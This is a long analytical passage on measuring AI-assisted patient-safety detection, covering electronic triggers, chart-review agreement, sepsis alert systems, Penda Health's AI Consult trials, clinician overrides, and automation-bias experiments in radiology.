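These percentages depend on which records the researchers count. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, a 2025 study of five departments, triggers flagged 2,937 records. Clinicians quickly dismissed 2,786 as unlikely to contain a missed diagnosis and read the other 151 in detail. They confirmed a missed diagnosis in 76, which is 50% of the records they read in detail but 2.6% of all flagged records. The 2.6% could be too low because nobody read the dismissed records in detail.

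The Stanford surgical program flagged 1,722 of 5,299 operations, and only 146 of those flags identified real infections. It still spared reviewers about two-thirds of the charts compared with reading them all. Miranti and colleagues caution that their hospital already uses software to select charts, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

The program also found every infection that the hospital's ordinary surveillance found. But that surveillance was the reference standard, so infections the surveillance missed could not lower the program's measured sensitivity.

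A low positive predictive value may be acceptable when incidents would otherwise go undetected. De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Approaches for Adverse Event Detection*, describe a classifier that searched nearly 300,000 clinical notes and found 34 severe incidents that staff had never reported. Only 28% of its flags were correct, so reviewers had to check about 120 flags to find the 34 incidents.

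Trained models can look much better in development than in use. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024) added trained models to two VA triggers and raised the positive predictive value from 48% to 92% for one and from 30% to 93% for the other. However, they had few labelled records, so they included the training records in this calculation, and the models may do less well on new patients.

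Test sets can also contain an unrealistic share of real events. In *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* (2025), the models' positive predictive values were 82% to 100% on balanced test sets and 0% to 16% on an imbalanced one. Rarity alone can cause such a drop. At 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 94% of flags are correct when half the records contain an error, but only 46% are correct when one in twenty does.

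### Agreement between chart reviewers

Two trained people can read the same record and disagree about whether harm occurred. In the study by Marks and colleagues, two physicians independently judged each of 288 emergency visits and agreed on 81.9%. Agreement between particular pairs of physicians ranged from 76.6% to 92.6%. Overall agreement was 0.77 after the researchers corrected for chance with Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive than κ to one answer being much more common than the other.

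A single reviewer is a weak reference standard. Basnet and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 37% of cases needed correction after one person had reviewed them. Some researchers have reviewers work together instead. For *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (2026), Katz, Dhankar and colleagues had two pharmacy students jointly label 1,085 primary-care notes, with a pharmacist to advise on difficult ones. Working together can make the labels more consistent, but researchers then can't measure how often the students would have disagreed.

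A program can agree closely with physicians and still overlook most missed diagnoses. Marks and colleagues compared six language models with the physicians. GPT-5 mini agreed with individual physicians most closely, with an average AC1 of 0.75, almost as high as the physicians' agreement with each other, but it found only 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4 found 28, but its AC1 was 0.31 because it also flagged many visits that the physicians considered sound. Only 13.5% of the visits contained a missed diagnosis, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched the final judgement 86.5% of the time.

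### Skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy

In those comparisons, the people and the models worked separately. Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, tested what happens when reviewers see a model's answer as they work. They studied skin reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer medicines that make the immune system more active. These reactions take many forms, and a rash in a cancer patient may instead come from an infection, another medicine or an existing skin disease.

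The researchers randomly selected 160 patients from a database of people who had received these medicines. They collected each patient's notes from two weeks before treatment until two years and 90 days after the first dose. A dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients read the charts and decided who had had a reaction, and these decisions were the reference standard.

Four reviewers who were not dermatologists received training from a specialist and practised on sample cases. They worked in two pairs and did not know the dermatologist's answers. One pair read the notes without help, while the other used a system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

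The researchers first removed duplicated and boilerplate text from the notes. They then retrieved passages by meaning and by keyword, including common phrases for recording that a patient had no reaction. One GPT-4o agent proposed a yes-or-no answer and a second agent checked it. Reviewers saw the answer with the supporting passages and could accept it, change it or look further before making their own decision.

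| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agreement within the pair | 76.5% | 92.6% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The first three figures imply that about 35% of the patients had a reaction. In 100 such patients, a reviewer without AI would miss about 7 reactions and wrongly record 8. With AI, the reviewer would miss about 3 and wrongly record 5. That would be a substantial improvement for reviewers without specialist training.

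The evidence is thin because each group had only two people. Lu and colleagues do not describe assigning reviewers to the groups at random, and one pair may have been better at the task. Having the same reviewers work both with and without AI, on different patients, would have reduced this problem. A single dermatologist also set the reference standard, and nobody measured whether a second would have agreed.

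The time saved is uncertain too. Reviewers estimated their own time in a survey after the study. The abstract gives a reduction of about half, but a figure legend gives 15 minutes without AI and 10 with it, a reduction of one-third.

Lu and colleagues also conclude that the assisted reviewers did better than the model alone, which had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.88. Those figures came from a separate set of 100 patients, so the gap may partly reflect differences in case difficulty. The paper does not separately report how often reviewers corrected a wrong AI answer or replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so their catch rate is unknown. Their sensitivity of 0.91 could mean that they corrected many of the model's mistakes, or that the model did better on these patients and they accepted nearly everything it proposed.

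### Why two reviewers may agree on the same mistake

Reviewers who rely on the same output will agree more often even if they are no more accurate, so the rise in κ from 0.50 to 0.82 may not reflect better judgement. Suppose half the records in a set contain a reaction, and two reviewers each judge 85% of the records correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 74.5% of the records, and κ is 0.49.

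Suppose both reviewers now use an AI that is also right 85% of the time, and each accepts its answer on a random 70% of the records and judges the rest alone. Both accept the same answer on 49% of the records and agree on 74.5% of the others. Their total agreement is therefore 87% and κ rises to 0.74, although each reviewer is still right only 85% of the time.

In the immunotherapy study, accuracy also improved, so shared reliance cannot explain the whole increase. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes each pair shared, assuming that both reviewers read the same records and that the scores are averages for the pair. Per 100 records, a reviewer without AI made about 16 mistakes, about 4 of which the partner also made. A reviewer with AI made about 8 mistakes, and the partner also made 4 or 5 of them. If the assisted reviewers' mistakes had been independent, they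 would have shared fewer than one.

On this estimate, the AI mostly removed mistakes that one reviewer made alone, and left about as many shared mistakes as before. The shared mistakes may come from wrong AI answers that both reviewers accepted, records that would mislead almost anyone, or errors by the dermatologist. The researchers could distinguish these causes by publishing the AI's answer beside each reviewer's decision. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI output test reviewers' reliance on the AI more directly.

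The estimate also reduces the protection a second reader provides. Without AI, a reviewer's partner gave the right answer in about three-quarters of the cases the reviewer got wrong, so comparing their answers would have exposed most of those mistakes. With AI, the comparison would have exposed fewer than half.

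## Acting on an alert about a patient under care

A nurse who gets a sepsis warning has to decide what to do while the patient may be getting worse, whereas a chart reviewer can set a difficult record aside and ask a colleague about it the next day. But the nurse can also do things a chart reviewer can't, such as repeat a measurement, question the patient or take blood. The first decision doesn't have to be final, because a doctor can start antibiotics on suspicion and stop them two days later if the tests find no infection.

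### Checks at the bedside

Suppose a 68-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Software warns of possible sepsis because his heart rate is 118, he is breathing 24 times a minute and his blood pressure is 92/54.

The nurse first checks whether the measurements are correct. A loose probe, a cuff of the wrong size or a reading typed into the wrong patient's record can set off a false alert. The nurse takes the blood pressure again, counts the breaths for a full minute and looks at the man. If the second reading is 128/76 and he feels well, the first was probably wrong.

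If the readings are real, the nurse checks whether they are new. A heart rate of 118 is less alarming in someone whose rate has been 110 for years than in someone whose rate was 76 at supper. Software that uses fixed limits responds the same way to both. A slow decline is harder to notice because each reading looks much like the one before, so the nurse compares tonight's values with yesterday's as well as with the last set.

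The doctor then considers other possible causes of the man's heart rate and breathing, such as bleeding, a blood clot in the lung or severe pain. Some of these are as urgent as sepsis. The man may be in danger even if the software's diagnosis is wrong, so the doctor continues the review after ruling out sepsis.

Clinicians can also stop looking too soon when they have an obvious explanation. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 4-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who was treating him, thought he had a cold. She received a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. A fever alone could explain that, but she listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

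Staff also check whether treatment has begun. If the surgeon ordered antibiotics at eight in the evening, an alert at two in the morning adds little to the diagnosis. It may still matter, because a patient who gets worse after six hours of treatment may need a different antibiotic or another operation.

How certain the doctor must be depends on the action. Let p be the probability of sepsis, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and C the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when

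p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold for acting is a 10% probability. Repeating a blood pressure reading takes a minute or two, so a much lower probability justifies it. The same warning can therefore be strong enough to send a nurse to the bedside but too weak to justify antibiotics. The formula leaves out the other patients who wait while the nurse responds.

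### Warnings sent straight to the treating clinician

Many hospitals send the alert directly to the people treating the patient. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of the US company Epic's electronic record system. In a 2021 test by researchers outside the company, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

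For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag 33 and miss the other 67. It would also flag about 242 patients who didn't have sepsis, so staff would check about eight flagged patients to find one who did.

Results elsewhere varied widely. Researchers often summarise such models with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the Epic model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

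The software is hard to evaluate partly because it keeps updating each patient's score. Many researchers use only the highest score from the whole stay. If a patient's score rises after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis, that method may count the warning as a success even though it came too late to help. Testing each prediction separately comes closer to showing what a nurse needs to know, which is whether the current warning means that the patient is becoming septic.

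*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The paper concludes that the model relied on signs of the clinicians' suspicion. Alerts from such a model mostly reach doctors who are already worried about the patient.

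At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The same paper attributes this to alert fatigue, workload and the model's failures. The figure doesn't measure how many patients staff neglected, because a nurse may examine a patient without acknowledging the alert, or the reverse.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is better than most earlier results, but because sepsis is uncommon among inpatients, the positive predictive value was still low and the number of alerts high.

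According to the study, hospitals should test the model on their own patients and silence some alerts. For example, a hospital could block repeat warnings about a patient for several hours. The nurse would then not have to dismiss the same message at every update, but the block could also hide a separate deterioration.

Johns Hopkins developed another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with continuing advice from nurses and intensive care doctors. *When the algorithm passes the test* describes that involvement as a major reason TREWS did better in practice, though it notes that the two systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received from hospitals.

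At one 285-bed hospital, TREWS replaced a rule that displayed a pop-up whenever a patient met two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ damage. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on interviews with 20 clinicians there in 2018 and 2019. Such interviews can show why staff accept a system, but not whether patients benefit.

The main evidence on patients comes from a 2022 study of more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they didn't. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* gives the difference as 18.2%, presumably in relative terms, and reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

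### Why a prompt response may not explain survival

The TREWS result comes from comparing patients whose doctors responded quickly with patients whose doctors didn't. The patients weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and the reasons for a slow response may also affect survival.

Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis have an alert. Half have an obvious infection, and 10% of them die. The other half have several illnesses at once, which makes the sepsis harder to recognise, and 20% of them die. Staff respond promptly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the others. Assume also that the speed of the response doesn't affect who survives.

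| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Late response | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower after a prompt response, even though the response saved nobody. Analysts can adjust for illnesses in the record, but not for a doctor's impression that the patient looked unwell. Staffing could also make mortality lower after prompt responses, since a ward with enough nurses to answer alerts quickly can do other work faster too. Early deaths could have the same effect, because a patient who dies an hour after the alert is unlikely to enter the prompt group.

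The bias can also make a prompt response look less useful than it is, if staff hurry to the sickest patients and leave milder cases until later. The TREWS result is encouraging, especially because early antibiotics could plausibly save lives, but the possibility of bias in either direction makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

Assigning the alert at random avoids most of these problems. In a cluster-randomised trial at one centre in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff used a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, describes this trial and finds that only three of its 11 studies measured what happened in real care, while the other eight reported only how the models performed.

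Faster treatment doesn't always lead to fewer deaths. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* describes an earlier warning system for patients outside intensive care. Of the patients in the group with alerts, 70.8% received at least one treatment or test for sepsis, compared with 55.8% of those in the group without. More of them received fluids, oxygen and stronger antibiotics, but deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay were similar in both groups. Some of the extra treatment may have gone to patients who would have recovered anyway, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

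### A nurse who screens the alert first

In another arrangement, a remote nurse reads the alerts first to spare ward staff the false ones. Kaiser Permanente, a US health provider, did this in its programme for detecting patient deterioration, which it reported in 2020. The nurse opens the patient's record, decides whether the alert deserves attention and contacts the hospital's staff if it does.

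Suppose the software produces 100 warnings a day and 12 are right, the same proportion as in the 2021 Epic validation. A screening nurse passes on 11 of the 12 correct warnings and 22 of the 88 false ones. The wards then receive 33 calls, a third of which are right, so a bedside nurse has a much better reason to respond. But screening adds some delay to every call, and one patient a day is missed unless the ward staff notice that patient themselves.

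A remote nurse can do some of the bedside checks from the record. The record shows whether an abnormal heart rate is new, whether a long-term illness explains it and whether a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. But it can't show that the blood pressure cuff was loose or that the patient has become confused since the last entry. When the record is unclear, the remote nurse has to phone the ward, which interrupts the staff the arrangement is meant to protect from interruptions.

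Specialist screeners also have the advantage that alerts are their main work. They don't have to leave another patient to read one, and with practice they can learn which patterns usually prove false. That practice could make them too quick to dismiss unusual cases, so a hospital needs to follow up some of the patients they decide not to call about.

*An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* gives some evidence that how an alert is delivered matters. The hospital replaced manual screening with electronic alerts, sent first to its telephone service and later to nurses' mobile phones. The time between triage and diagnosis fell after each change. Mortality also fell over the last three years, but the study had no comparison group, so other improvements in care could explain the drop. The alerts went to nurses who could respond directly, so this is weak evidence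 about remote screening. A fairer test would compare hospitals that have a screening team with similar hospitals that don't, over the same months.

### A language model that checks the clinician's plan

Sepsis software monitors measurements and can warn about a patient nobody is thinking about. Language models can instead look for mistakes in a diagnosis and plan that the clinician has written. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built such a tool, AI Consult, on GPT-4o. Njeri was using it when she found the heart defect. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship.

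The model reads the notes each time a clinician finishes an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up means there is a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may keep the plan.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how Penda adjusted the timing and thresholds of its alerts. At first the model ran only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to change the plan. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about missing details in the history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning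 would appear.

For the study, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

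After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

During that first month, the effect on treatment errors was only 4%, and compatible with no effect. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved in almost as many visits as clinicians who couldn't, about 35–40% in both groups. Penda then began coaching. Managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues', and experienced users showed others how the alerts had helped. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Some of the fall may come from clinicians writing notes that clear the alerts, but the lower rate of treatment errors suggests that many also changed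 their treatment plans.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group.

The colours were informative but far from reliable:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
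| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Physicians found an error in one in three treatment plans marked with a green tick, so a clinician who treated green as approval would miss many mistakes. For the choice of tests, the colour made no clear difference, and the error rate was about 30% for all three colours.

These figures depend on physicians who often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, κ for whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29. The physicians also judged only what the clinician wrote, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so a reviewer could mistake a better description of the same care for better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the physicians.

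Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, and the difference grew with the number of times the model ran.

### Better notes or better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers who only read notes overestimate the benefit. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician examined each patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The comparison used 491 of the study's 660 visits because a software error had fixed the order of the plans in the earlier visits.

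Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the advice was helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own. After receiving the advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infection, and they didn't detect significantly more cases of these conditions.

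The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third. They chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so human review did little to separate good advice from bad. These health workers were seeing more complex patients than they normally treat and would have referred 77% of them to a physician. More experienced clinicians might therefore choose better.

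A larger trial then tested Penda's own tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, and death. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each case counted as a treatment failure.

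Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The 23% decrease in failures that WEMU reports is this adjusted result, not the difference in the raw counts.

The two results point in opposite directions, possibly because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. If treatment fails more often at such clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

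The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller one. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The trial may also understate the effect because of clinicians' earlier use of the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, and Penda had offered an older version of the tool since February 2024. If clinicians retain what they learn from the alerts, some in the control group may already have been avoiding mistakes that earlier alerts had flagged.

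Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. But the trial found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever or in care for high blood pressure and malnutrition. The Nigerian result is a reason to give these more specific measures at least as much weight as the ratings. The extra consultation time had nearly disappeared, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

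### What an override means

Clinicians override an alert when they continue with their plan despite it. Drug-interaction warnings are the most familiar example. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a medicine that prevents blood clots, and the software warns that the combination can cause bleeding. The doctor already knows this but wants that antibiotic because the infection resists others, and orders a clotting test for three days later. Overriding the warning is good care here, but it would be a mistake if the doctor hadn't read the warning and had arranged no test.

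The override rate counts appropriate and inappropriate overrides alike. Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 interaction warnings. Experts read the records and find that 750 of the overrides were appropriate, for instance because the patient had taken both medicines safely for years or the doctor had arranged monitoring. The override rate is 90%, but doctors wrongly overrode only 150 of the 1,000 warnings. The high rate mainly shows that the software warns about too many harmless prescriptions.

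Researchers also have to follow the patients to connect overrides with harm. Suppose 6 of the 150 patients with an inappropriate override later bleed, and 9 of the 750 with an appropriate one. The risk is 4% in the first group and 1.2% in the second. At the lower rate, about 2 of the 150 would have bled anyway, so the inappropriate overrides may account for about 4 cases. This estimate assumes that the two groups otherwise had a similar risk of bleeding.

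Penda's trial provides real figures of this kind for language-model alerts. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It then judged whether the clinician's response was justified:

| Clinician's response to the advice | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
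| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

In this sample, unlike the invented one, most overrides looked wrong to the experts. That doesn't establish that the clinicians were careless, because the experts saw what the clinicians had typed, but not whether a patient had refused a test or a pharmacy had run out of a medicine. In the earlier Penda study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

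The clinician may never have seen the alert. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died during the first weeks of the earlier study. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At the time, red alerts didn't appear reliably on the screen and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician ignored the alerts or never saw them. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat also died in the group without the tool, where the software had produced red alerts for the patient but didn't show them to the clinician. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

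Some advice is harmful, so fewer overrides would not necessarily make patients safer. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 records from Penda's clinics from mid-2024, before the redesigned tool was introduced. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, so clinicians kept out only about 42%. In 118 encounters, a risk present in the clinician's first version of the notes was gone from the final version.

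Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they weren't accepting everything the model wrote. They ignored much useful advice but still adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations. Coaching that only rewards clinicians for following alerts could lead them to adopt more of both, so a clinic also needs to record how often its staff reject wrong advice.

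## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong AI outputs

Reviewers catch some wrong AI outputs but miss many. When researchers put errors into AI-drafted messages to patients, only 25–35% of doctors dealt adequately with each error. Radiologists who saw wrong AI scores for mammograms gave the right score 20–46% of the time, depending on their experience. In other studies, wrong advice caused errors in only 7%, or even 0.2%, of decisions, but those percentages are of all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right.

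The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer corrects. To measure it, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong and what the reviewer did with each one. Routine records seldom show both, and the immunotherapy chart study did not report a catch rate. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, few of which used safety alerts.

### Accepting a wrong finding and missing what the AI missed

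Psychologists divide automation bias into commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. Researchers first described both in aviation.

Studies also differ in whether they measure what the reviewer would have done alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, count only "negative consultations", in which a person has the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. Suppose ten radiologists read a scan with a wrong AI finding and eight of them end up wrong. The catch rate is 20%. If five of the eight would have made the same mistake without the software, the AI misled only three people. A hospital that relies on review as a safeguard needs the catch rate, because a wrong reading is equally bad for the patient whether or not the AI caused it.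 To find out whether the software makes its doctors worse, the hospital needs the count of negative consultations.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can also reject output that was right. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, a the share of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts, and o the share of right outputs the reviewer overrides. Then

final error = e × a + (1 − e) × o

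Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 10% are wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 wrong outputs and accepts the other 60, but also overrides 5% of the 900 right ones, which creates 45 new mistakes. The final error rate is 10.5%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the catch rate, 1 − a, is greater than o × (1 − e) / e. That threshold rises quickly as the AI improves:

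| AI outputs that are wrong | Catch rate needed if the reviewer overrides 5% of right outputs | Catch rate needed if the reviewer overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 2% | Impossible | 49% |

With a very accurate system, then, a reviewer has to be careful about overriding it as well as good at spotting its mistakes.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. A reviewer who wrongly changes 45 correct "no sepsis" results, causing unnecessary blood tests, but also finds 40 untreated cases of sepsis has done well, even though the error rate rises. When there are more than two possible answers, *a* should also include wrong outputs that the reviewer replaces with a different wrong answer.

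Review can greatly reduce errors when false alerts are common and easy to recognise. In the hospital example with 100,000 admissions, review reduced the total number of false flags and missed injuries from 5,150 to 775. That calculation assumed that the reviewer rejects 90% of false flags, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that the rate would be so high.

### Wrong scores on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale doctors use to classify findings in breast images and help decide what to do next. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

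The last column of the table combines the results for right and wrong suggestions in the proportions of the 40-image test.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

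The suggestions were correct 70% of the time. The first two groups therefore did worse than someone who copied every suggestion would have, and the very experienced group did about the same. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, and Dratsch was surprised that the wrong suggestions affected even them.

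Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. On the study's measure of this bias, they scored 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In screening, such a category can lead to more tests for a healthy woman.

Inexperienced readers were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was right and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong. Because every reading came with a suggestion, this 60-point gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have scored 55% alone, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 35 points and right ones raised it by about 25.

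*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, judges the within-reader comparison to be strong but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave readers a reason to trust it. Radiologists who used such a poor system for months might learn to distrust it if someone told them which suggestions were wrong.

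The nearest equivalent in drug safety is software that proposes a causality category for a report. Like radiologists, assessors choose between neighbouring categories with unclear boundaries, so a suggestion could easily sway their decision. But they usually have more time than a radiologist reading many screening images, and they can ask the reporter for missing facts.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI software's marks and once without. Some marks pointed to harmless variations in the arteries, such as a small funnel-shaped widening where a vessel branches off. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when the marks were hidden, but in only 7 of 30 when they were shown. The number fell from 18 to 14 among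 moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

The software, not the difficulty of the images, caused the fall from 19 to 7. The images were still difficult, because even very experienced readers suspected something in only 11 of 30 unaided readings. The most experienced readers' results did not change with the software, but with so few readers, this is weak evidence that expertise protects people completely.

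### Cancers the software did not mark

Software can also mislead radiologists by marking nothing. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports an experiment in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer. Among 100 women with cancer, that would mean 32 more missed cases.

The researchers also tracked the radiologists' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, the radiologists fixated on it less often and for a shorter time. This suggests that part of the problem was that they didn't look at the cancer enough to judge it, rather than that they saw something suspicious and accepted the software's opinion.

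Older studies of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on an image, found similar failures. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises several. In one, incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified without help. In another, by Povyakalo and colleagues, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancer from normal tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. An average over all the readers would have hidden most of that loss.

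The Povyakalo result suggests that experts are not necessarily safer. Skilled readers may resist a false mark because they can see that the tissue is normal, but they also have more accuracy to lose if they search less carefully when the software marks nothing on an image.

These experiments apply to safety work wherever the reviewer can see all the material. A chart reviewer who gets a record with the relevant passages highlighted may read the rest less closely, and a nurse may worry less about a patient with no warning on the screen.

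### A biased model and its explanations

Software could in principle help reviewers by showing the reasons for its output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians when a model is systematically biased, meaning it errs in a consistent way rather than at random.

Researchers recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports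 that two of the descriptions came without AI predictions, to measure how well the clinicians did unaided.

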